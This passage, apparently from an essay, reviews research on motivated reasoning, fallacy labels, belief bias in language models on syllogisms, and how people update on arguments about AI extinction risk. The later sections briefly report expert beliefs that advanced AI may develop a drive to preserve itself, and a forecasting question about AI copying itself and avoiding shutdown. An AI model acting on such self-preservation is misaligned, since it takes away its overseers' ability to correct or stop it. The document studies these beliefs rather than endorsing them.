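Nobody seems to have tested the argument from fallacy directly. All the experiments above used evidence that was weak from the start, not an argument that people later found to be flawed.

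A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people commit the argument from fallacy. Researchers could give half the participants an argument for a claim, followed by a clear refutation of that argument, and give the other half neither. They would then ask everyone how probable the claim is. If the first group rated it less probable, that would suggest they had committed the fallacy. The researchers would have to say that they had picked the argument at random from a large collection, because participants who took it for an advocate's best case could reasonably lower their confidence when it failed. People might also make the opposite mistake and remain too confident because the refuted argument had stuck in their minds.

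The refutation would have to attack only the argument. In a survey about AI risk described later, counterarguments changed the result, but a counterargument may give people a new reason to think a claim is false as well as remove a reason to believe it.

### Fallacy labels

People have to recognise a fallacy before they can discount an argument for containing one, and philosophers disagree about how much the traditional labels help. The philosopher Maarten Boudry used to ask his students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, he says that they began to see fallacies everywhere and stopped engaging with an argument's content once they had labelled it. When he checked, most of the labels were wrong. He tried the exercise himself and found hardly any clear examples.

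Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, explain this with a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. The fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, for example, is to infer that one event caused another because it came first. The argument is clearly invalid if it is supposed to prove its conclusion, but hardly anyone uses it that way. People commonly use it to show only that the conclusion is more likely, and that use is often reasonable.

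One of their examples is a person who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom and blames the mushroom. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the mushroom was poisonous, and a poisonous one would make them sick 80% of the time. If they would otherwise feel sick on only 1% of afternoons, the probability that it was poisonous rises to about 81%. If they were on a plane, and would feel sick on 20% of flights anyway, it rises to only about 17%. The argument has the same form in both cases, so we can't tell how strong it is from a label based on its form.

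Ulrike Hahn, who also worked on the faint praise study, and Mike Oaksford had already used probability to make this point about other fallacies. Textbooks often illustrate the argument from ignorance with the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But it seems reasonable to say that a drug is safe because researchers have looked for side effects and found none. On Hahn and Oaksford's account, the two arguments differ in how likely the search was to find something. If trials would have detected a dangerous side effect 95% of the time, finding none favours safety by a ratio of 20. Whether or not ghosts exist, we would expect to have no proof that they don't, so the ratio is close to 1.

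Even if you are right to call an argument a fallacy, it therefore doesn't follow that you should go back to your prior. Logicians would say that Ana's argument about the dark café commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, yet it rightly raised her probability from 10% to 40%. The reader who discounted a test of a memory pill because its manufacturer might have run it was arguing *ad hominem*, or judging a claim by who made it. She was right to discount the test, but she would have been wrong to conclude that the pill didn't work.

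The neurologist Steven Novella accepts the dilemma but denies that it makes the labels useless. In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017), he argues that many real arguments are qualified just enough to sound reasonable but are still clearly bad. His examples include people who can't identify a light in the sky and conclude it is an alien spacecraft, and people who feel better after acupuncture and conclude it worked. He also reports that Pigliucci, one of Boudry's co-authors, disagrees with Boudry's final conclusions.

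Novella accuses Boudry of the false continuum, the fallacy of denying a distinction because there is no sharp line between the two sides. For example, some people are tall even though there is no exact height at which people become tall. The accusation partly misses the point, because Boudry and his co-authors deny that you can pick out the better arguments with a list of forms, not that some arguments are much better than others. Other readers wrote letters accusing Boudry of the straw man, false alternatives and incomplete evidence. In *Playing Fallacy "Gotcha!"* (2018), he answered that these letters illustrated his complaint that people use labels instead of arguments.

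Novella's examples are a better objection, because the mistakes in them are real even if nobody claims to have a deductive proof. One commenter on Boudry's essay gives another example. News reports often imply that a certain parenting style makes children well adjusted because the two go together, but well-adjusted children may be easier to raise that way. People who accept such a report are overestimating the strength of the evidence, and a reminder that correlation isn't causation might help them notice.

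It is harder to say how common such mistakes are. Ariel's *The Fallacy Guide* suggests that fallacies may seem rare only because textbooks use short, invented examples. Students in Ariel's course at Tel Aviv University look for real ones, discuss them in groups and publish them in an online guide. This shows that people can find plausible examples when they look, but Boudry's students also found plausible examples, and most turned out not to be fallacies. Even a carefully checked collection wouldn't show how often fallacies occur, because the students aren't sampling arguments at random.

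Fallacy labels seem most useful as reminders of what to check. "Argument from ignorance" should remind someone who sees a strange light to ask whether they could have recognized a plane. In *Two tier fallacy theory*, Hinton and Wagemans (2025) propose first identifying the type of argument someone has made, then evaluating it separately. Novella recommends using the labels mainly on one's own reasoning, because anyone motivated enough can make almost any argument look like a fallacy.

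## Do ability, training or outside judges reduce the error?

People who are good with numbers or logic make fewer mistakes, but they don't seem to be much less biased towards conclusions they like. Telling people to be fair or logical has had weak or inconsistent effects. Hiding the result, or having people imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way, seems to help more. Some language models judge simple syllogisms almost perfectly whatever the conclusion, but this doesn't show that they would judge everyday arguments as fairly.

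### Are numerate people more biased?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, compared two explanations of why people disagree about politically contested facts. One is that people misunderstand the evidence, in which case those who are good with numbers should disagree less. The other is that people use their abilities to defend their own group's views, in which case those who are good with numbers might disagree more.

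The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and one table of made-up results. Some tables were about whether a skin cream cured rashes, and others were about whether banning people from carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of a gun-control table:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
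| **Cities with gun control** | 223 | 75 |
| **Cities without gun control** | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with gun control (25%) and in only 21 of the 128 cities without it (16%), so the cities with gun control did better. Gun control can seem to increase crime because 223, the number of cities with gun control where crime rose, is much larger than any other number in the table. That number is so large partly because more than twice as many cities had gun control as did not. Kahan and his colleagues chose numbers for which the usual shortcuts give the wrong answer. They could make the same numbers support the opposite conclusion by swapping the column headings.

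Overall, 59% of people got their table wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, who answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly, 75% were right about the skin cream but 57% about guns. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin cream. On guns, people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. The researchers estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people with three correct numeracy answers and 45 points for those with seven. The larger gap among more numerate people is known as motivated numeracy.

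The numerate people were much better than others at reading welcome tables but hardly any better at reading unwelcome ones. Kahan and colleagues think people look again when a shortcut leads to an answer they dislike, and numerate people can then find the mistake. They think numerate people stop, as everyone else does, when the shortcut leads to an answer they like. The students who wanted a rule to be false in the selection task behaved similarly, and Erica Dawson worked on both experiments.

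However, the estimated difference between the two gaps was imprecise: 20 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 36. Only about a tenth of the participants scored seven or more on the numeracy test, and about half of those, roughly 55 people, would have seen a gun table. The estimate for the highly numerate therefore depends heavily on a statistical model fitted to all participants.

### The replications

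An early attempt to repeat the result, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning in general but no motivated numeracy. Kahan objected that the new study differed too much from his to count as a failed replication, for instance in its size and in how much its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. His emails are reproduced in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018).

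That objection is harder to make against the later study *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. People again read tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs. But numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited them.

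A footnote in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four other papers that didn't find the effect. One is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose plan was recorded before data collection. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Strömbäck and colleagues as an exception.

In their own first experiment, with 974 people in the UK, Gustafsson and his colleagues used tables about whether German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. They compared people who scored very low and very high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. On their first attempt, low scorers were right 71% of the time when support for extremism had fallen and 52% when it had risen. High scorers were right 31% and 54% of the time, though the gap between their two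 scores wasn't statistically significant. The researchers detected no larger bias among numerate people.

The most numerate people lost more accuracy than the least numerate when the topic was political. They were right 89% of the time about a skin cream and 68% about prayer rooms, while the least numerate did poorly on both (41% and 47%). So a political topic may stop people from using their skill without making the more skilled people more partisan. But these comparisons are noisy. Even on the skin cream, the accuracy of people high in authoritarianism differed by about 30 points depending on whether the cream worked, and there is no obvious political explanation for that difference.

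The basic bias doesn't appear on every topic either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics. The study had 1,114 participants, roughly as many as the original experiment on guns.

Most of the evidence now suggests that people often read data more accurately when they like the result, and that numeracy improves their accuracy without worsening this bias. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook likewise found that better reasoners tended to hold more pro-science beliefs on a range of controversial issues, with little sign of motivated reasoning. Taber and Lodge found more polarization among people who knew a lot about politics, but those people may also care more about politics, and political knowledge is different from numeracy.

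### Intelligence and working memory

Myside bias is the tendency to judge and produce evidence in favour of one's own opinions. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that it has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, American students read about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. When the car was German, 78% thought the United States should ban it, but only 51% thought Germany should ban it when the car was American. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests were no more even-handed.

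Ability seems to help more with belief bias in syllogisms. Robison and Unsworth found that people with more working memory (the capacity to hold and use information while thinking) did better when logic and belief conflicted. One plausible reason is that experimenters usually tell people to ignore their beliefs when judging syllogisms. Capable people may be better at following that instruction, but may not think to set their beliefs aside when judging a dangerous car. The evidence from syllogisms is also ambiguous, because people can do better either by reasoning better in general or by giving less weight to belief.

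### Telling people to be logical

Instructions can reduce belief bias but don't reliably remove it, which suggests that capable people aren't biased only because nobody asks them not to be. In 1992, Newstead and colleagues explained at greater length that a conclusion follows only if it must be true given the premises, and belief then had much less influence. Evans, Newstead and others tested similar instructions in *Debiasing by Instruction* (1994), but the results were mixed, and a good deal of bias could remain. The stronger instructions in the third Plymouth experiment hadn't removed the bias either.

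Asking people to think harder doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, Annika Svedholm-Häkkinen and Mika Kiikeri (2022) tracked people's mouse movements as they judged fallacies and reasonable arguments. Some were told to go with their first impression and others to think analytically. Those told to think analytically took longer but didn't change their minds more often. When people chose the wrong answer, their mouse movements often veered towards the right one on the way. This suggests that many of them had some sense of the right answer without deliberating, and that extra time did little to help them act on it.

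Making the evidence easier to read may help more. Gustafsson and colleagues had people try the table about prayer rooms or skin cream, then showed it to them again with the calculation and the resulting percentages written out. Accuracy rose only from 53% to 63%, and the bias fell only slightly. Many people had probably skipped the explanation, since they had little to lose by answering wrongly. In a second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages inside the table, and the bias fell substantially.

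The researchers also describe two earlier attempts by others to reduce the bias. Making the difference between the numbers larger barely helped, perhaps because people still had to work out the proportions, but a graph showing the most likely values in a forecast helped a lot. These remedies work only when somebody who understands the evidence has already decided how to present it, and when an argument is disputed, people may disagree about that too.

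### Imagining the opposite result

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the Stanford death penalty experiment with different instructions in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had found the opposite result. Students told to be objective were about as biased as those given no special instructions, while those who imagined the opposite result showed little or no bias in their ratings.

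The original experiment found a large bias, so removing most or all of it is a large effect. One experiment with students is not enough to establish its size, but it makes sense that this instruction would work better than telling people to be objective. People who think they are already objective see nothing to change when told to be, but the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

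One objection to the instruction is that a result can be a fair clue to how well a study was done. The two imaginary readers of a death penalty study reasonably used the result that way, so the instruction would make their ratings slightly less informed. But it needn't distort their conclusions about the death penalty, because they should agree about how strongly the study supports deterrence even when their ratings differ. The instruction should also discourage them from counting their doubts twice.

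### Judging the method before seeing the result

Researchers can go further and use blind analysis, which is common in parts of physics. A computer hides the true result, for example by adding a secret number to it. The physicists choose their methods, look for errors and decide which data to exclude before they remove the number. If they could see the result while they worked, they might look for errors only when it surprised them and stop once it looked right. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended the practice to other sciences in *Hide results to seek the truth* (2015). It is hard to say how much it helps, because we don't know what the same scientists would have concluded without it.

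Registered reports apply the same idea to publication. Reviewers judge a study's question and method before anyone collects the data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, if the researchers follow their plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

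Only part of this large difference comes from reviewers judging methods by their results. Outside registered reports, researchers may also leave disappointing studies unpublished, or try several analyses and report the one that worked. They may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

The conclusion of an ordinary argument is harder to hide. A reader could give a probability for each premise before seeing the conclusion. If the argument is valid, those probabilities would limit how much the reader could consistently doubt the conclusion. But readers can often guess the conclusion in advance. Just reading the premises first isn't a reliable remedy either. In the experiment on presentation order, changing the order of premises and conclusion made no difference to the influence of belief. Another approach is structured debate between people who disagree, which researchers have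 tried with forecasters of AI risk.

### Can a language model ignore the conclusion?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on text by people, who often make these errors. The models may therefore be flawed outside judges, even though they have no political party or health of their own at stake.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families on 1,280 syllogisms, holding back 30% of them for the final test. They first asked for an immediate answer of "valid" or "invalid", then had the models reason step by step before answering. These are the percentages of arguments accepted by two of the models and by the students in the third Plymouth experiment:

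| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, immediate answer | 100 | 29 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, a believable conclusion raised its acceptance of arguments by 35 percentage points, averaged across valid and invalid arguments, compared with about 50 points for the students. Across all ten models, the effect ranged from 6 to 42 points with immediate answers and from about −1 to 15 points with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect with immediate answers, was the only model that didn't improve with step-by-step reasoning.

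The models' mistakes also differed from the students'. Belief had more influence on the students when an argument was invalid. In nine of the ten models answering immediately, it had more influence when an argument was valid, and in the tenth it made no difference. A particular risk with such models is therefore that they will call a valid argument for a surprising claim invalid.

Bertolazzi and his colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for arguments that a model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. They computed a second direction the same way from statements that the model classified as true or false.

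The directions for validity and truth were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The direction for validity was much less similar to unrelated ones, such as the direction for harmlessness. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction for truth during the validity task, many of the models' answers flipped. They suspect that the overlap comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write have true premises, so few have false conclusions.

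To reduce the bias, the researchers took the average activations from the validity task, subtracted the average from the true-or-false task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. The effect of belief fell from 35 points to 7 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 4 in Qwen3-14B. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the layer where the change worked best. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was true. Step-by-step reasoning left slightly more bias in this model but raised its accuracy to about 95%, so it would be the better choice for most users.

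### Models that nearly always get the logic right

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models from eight organisations on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 were right at least 99% of the time. Their accuracy was less than two percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when the two conflicted. Kimi-K2-Instruct and DeepSeek V3.1 were right about 96% of the time, with gaps of about eight points.

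The other eight were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two versions of Qwen3-Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B and four Llama models. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%, and some were much more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Twelve of the 14 models had a gap in this direction, the largest being 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The larger gaps are hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the test. Half the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers grouped conclusions about blargs with the unbelievable ones. From the totals they report, 64 of the 82 problems in which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in which they "conflicted". A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias.

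Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so most of its gap could come from calling nearly everything invalid. Gemma 3 27B tended to accept arguments, and did 14 points worse when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. In Bertolazzi's experiment, which compared valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid with invalid, Gemma showed an ordinary belief bias of 18 points. The four best models made so few mistakes that a tendency to accept or reject arguments couldn't distort their gaps much.

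Poddar and colleagues also concluded that models are better at logical form than at judging plausibility, because the models' answers matched validity 82% of the time and believability only 56%. But the researchers never asked the models whether the conclusions were believable. They rescored the answers about validity, counting "valid" as correct when the conclusion was believable and "invalid" as correct when it wasn't. Validity and believability agreed in 82 of the 160 problems, so a perfect judge of validity would score 51% on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52%. A model that follows the instructions should therefore get a low score, which isn't evidence that models are bad at recognising plausible claims.

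The two papers are largely consistent. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that belief strongly influenced fairly small models when they answered immediately, but much less when they reasoned first. Poddar and colleagues found almost no influence in the best models they tested. Neither paper covers the strongest models released in 2026. Simple syllogisms couldn't show much improvement in those models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already made fewer than five mistakes per thousand.

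### From syllogisms to political arguments

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used material closer to everyday arguments. They gave ten models the information and questions from four experiments on political opinions about subjects such as oil drilling and tax cuts. The original researchers had tried to make people more partisan or more careful, for example by telling them they would have to justify their opinions. In two of the experiments, people also rated the strength of arguments.

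The models were GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 4, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. None of the models' answers reliably changed between versions as people's had. The changes in GPT-4o mini's answers were moderately similar to people's in one experiment (a rank correlation of 0.53), but tended to go in the opposite direction in another (−0.26). Only three models answered often enough to be compared with people in all four experiments.

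This doesn't show that the models were impartial, because a model that favoured one side every time, whatever the instructions, would also fail to reproduce the human pattern. The models' ratings of arguments were also only loosely connected to their opinions. In the two experiments that asked for ratings, people's support for a policy closely followed how strong they found the arguments for it compared with those against it, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. For o3-mini, the most consistent model across both, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66.

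How a user sets up the question may also matter. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models showed something like human motivated reasoning after researchers assigned them a persona, such as a political affiliation. Pate's team gave some models demographic details in one of its four experiments and still didn't reproduce the human results. Even so, someone who wants a fair judgment would be wise not to tell the model which side they are on.

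A user can also test a model's judgment by replacing the subject of an argument with invented words and asking again. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 76% of the time. If the answers differ, the subject has probably influenced at least one of them. This test works only for validity. Most everyday arguments aren't valid, and their strength depends on facts about the subject. For example, nobody can judge how strongly dark windows suggest that a café has closed if invented words replace "windows" and "café". For these arguments, a user could instead ask the model to rate two studies with the same method and opposite results, as the researchers did with the students at Stanford.

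## What happens when people are given arguments about AI risk?

Most people who read or hear an argument that AI could cause human extinction keep the estimate they started with. Those who change it usually raise it, though in one small poll they usually lowered it when each argument came with counterarguments. These results don't show whether people judge arguments about AI by their conclusions. To find that out, researchers would have to keep an argument the same and change how welcome its conclusion is, and nobody seems to have published such a study as of 2026. The existing studies can only help answer the narrower question of whether different priors, unfamiliar ideas or weak arguments could explain the responses without any bias.

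### Polls of the American public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest poll. People first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away much of humanity's power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

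In the first poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. People often lowered their estimates while calling the argument fairly compelling. The researchers dropped the counterarguments from the second and fourth polls, and estimates then rose overall. In the largest poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between raising and lowering about 6% of the time. The average estimate started at 24%, and the arguments raised it by about 1.3 percentage points.

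People in the first poll may have had good reasons to lower their estimates, rather than seizing on any excuse to reject a frightening conclusion. A counterargument is new evidence, so someone who had barely thought about AI and guessed 24% could reasonably lower that figure after reading why the danger might not arise. They may also have assumed that the argument they read was the best one available, in which case a weak one could fairly lower their estimate. The researchers also compared one small group with different people in later polls, rather than randomly assigning the counterarguments.

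One of the eleven arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. If the groups were about equal, only 45 or so people read each argument, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. Still, if the ratings measured how well an argument supports its conclusion, this one should have come clearly last, but the average ratings of all eleven were between 2 and 3. People may just have been reading quickly. Or they may have rated how believable they found the claim about music and ignored whether it had anything to do with a threat to humanity, much as the students at Plymouth accepted invalid arguments for things they believed.

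The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. The mean initial estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so participants who started near either figure and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates. We therefore can't tell whether lowering an estimate is an unreasonable response to an argument for AI risk without knowing the reader's initial estimate and what probability the argument implies.

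People also gave substantially lower estimates when they answered by choosing from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Because the estimates were so unstable, an average change of 1.3 points is hard to interpret.

### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found a larger change. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI might cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

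About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody did much to slow the companies developing it. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. For one person who started at 50.5%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would produce the same rise. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

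People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. The rest of the pattern is roughly what we would expect if people were updating on evidence. People who have heard an argument before have already adjusted their estimates, so they learn nothing new from hearing it again.

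But if these arguments permanently raise people's estimates, those who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. In fact, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event. The effect of the arguments may fade, or people who read more about AI risk may also come across good replies to them. Newcomers who choose to attend an event about human extinction may also be unusually worried to begin with. A survey taken immediately after the event can't distinguish between these explanations.

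There was no comparison group either, so some of the rise could come from wanting to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study. The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

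We can't learn much from an audience like this about how people treat a conclusion they find absurd. Some did start with fairly low estimates, though, with 43% putting the risk below 40%. People's starting estimates didn't significantly predict whose estimates changed. If only those who already believed the conclusion had taken the argument seriously, only their estimates should have risen. The result is weak evidence against that explanation, partly because people near the top of the scale had little room to move up and partly because wide ranges hide small changes.

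Kestin raised counterarguments during the conversation, for example that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Estimates still went up, unlike in the first AI Impacts poll. One difference is that Soares could answer the counterarguments. A reader of the AI Impacts post had suggested printing a reply under each counterargument to see whether that would cancel its effect. That experiment would be easy to run and would test the effect of replies better than comparing a lecture with a poll.

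### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, suggests that experts' doubts about the risk may come more from not knowing the research on AI safety than from disagreeing with it. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

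The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. They also thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as did 77% of all respondents.

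Such clusters of beliefs don't show whether people chose their premises to suit their conclusions, because consistent people will have clustered beliefs whichever way they reasoned. Someone who has decided that the risk is overstated may find "we can just turn it off" plausible for that reason. But someone who first became convinced that we can turn AI off should also conclude that the risk is overstated.

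Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. One term Field asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

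Ignorance could cause this difference, but people who are worried about AI also have more reason to read about it. The overall correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Much of that correlation could come from the ten or so safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme. They knew the vocabulary, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 among academics.

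Field also tried to change people's minds, which is a better test of cause and effect. Respondents read one of four randomly chosen texts. Three were warnings:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI systems might pursue goals we don't want
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher

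The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither human extinction nor AI that outperforms human scientists. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Field thinks this supports the idea that the two views are robust, and that people may be defensive. But only 87 people got this far, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. The result is therefore compatible with experts resisting the warnings, but also with experts responding about as much as the Harvard audience did.

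In the written comments that Field quotes, people object to the same kind of text in different ways. Asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one expert said that you can't assume a trend on a graph will continue. This is an objection to the reasoning, and whether it's right doesn't depend on the conclusion. Another expert complained that the United States was copying Europe by restricting AI while its enemies caught up, which is an objection to what might happen if people believed the warning. Field chose these comments as examples, so we can't tell from them how common either kind of objection is.

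### Eight weeks of discussion

If people still disagree after studying each other's arguments for weeks, unfamiliarity with those arguments is a poor explanation. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk. Nine of these were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), and two were experts on AI or related subjects. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk. The institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

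Participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These are the median answers the institute published in 2024:

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
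| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 in odds and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3, so the two groups moved by fairly similar amounts. The changes look much less alike in percentage points, with a rise of 0.02 for the sceptics and a fall of five for the concerned group, because the sceptics started at only 0.10%. At the end, the two groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 200.

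Percentage points can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose both groups had seen evidence ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and both had weighed it correctly. The sceptics would have gone from 0.1% to 1% and the concerned group from 25% to 77%, tripling the gap. A gap that stays wide therefore doesn't show that either group ignored the other's arguments.

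Many participants said that their changes had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Small changes of mind also seem to be normal in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars in other fields who described their own collaborations with opponents, about 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

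The institute considered four explanations for the remaining disagreement. One was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. It found moderate evidence against this, because the participants had spent a lot of time on the project and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer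 to bring them only about 1.2 points closer. So most of the disagreement was not about the short-term questions they had thought of.

The institute found much more support for its other two explanations, that the groups had different expectations about the distant future and different general views of how the world works. Both groups thought highly capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how long it would take to far surpass humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

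The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the continents. Both observations are fair, but they suggest very different priors.

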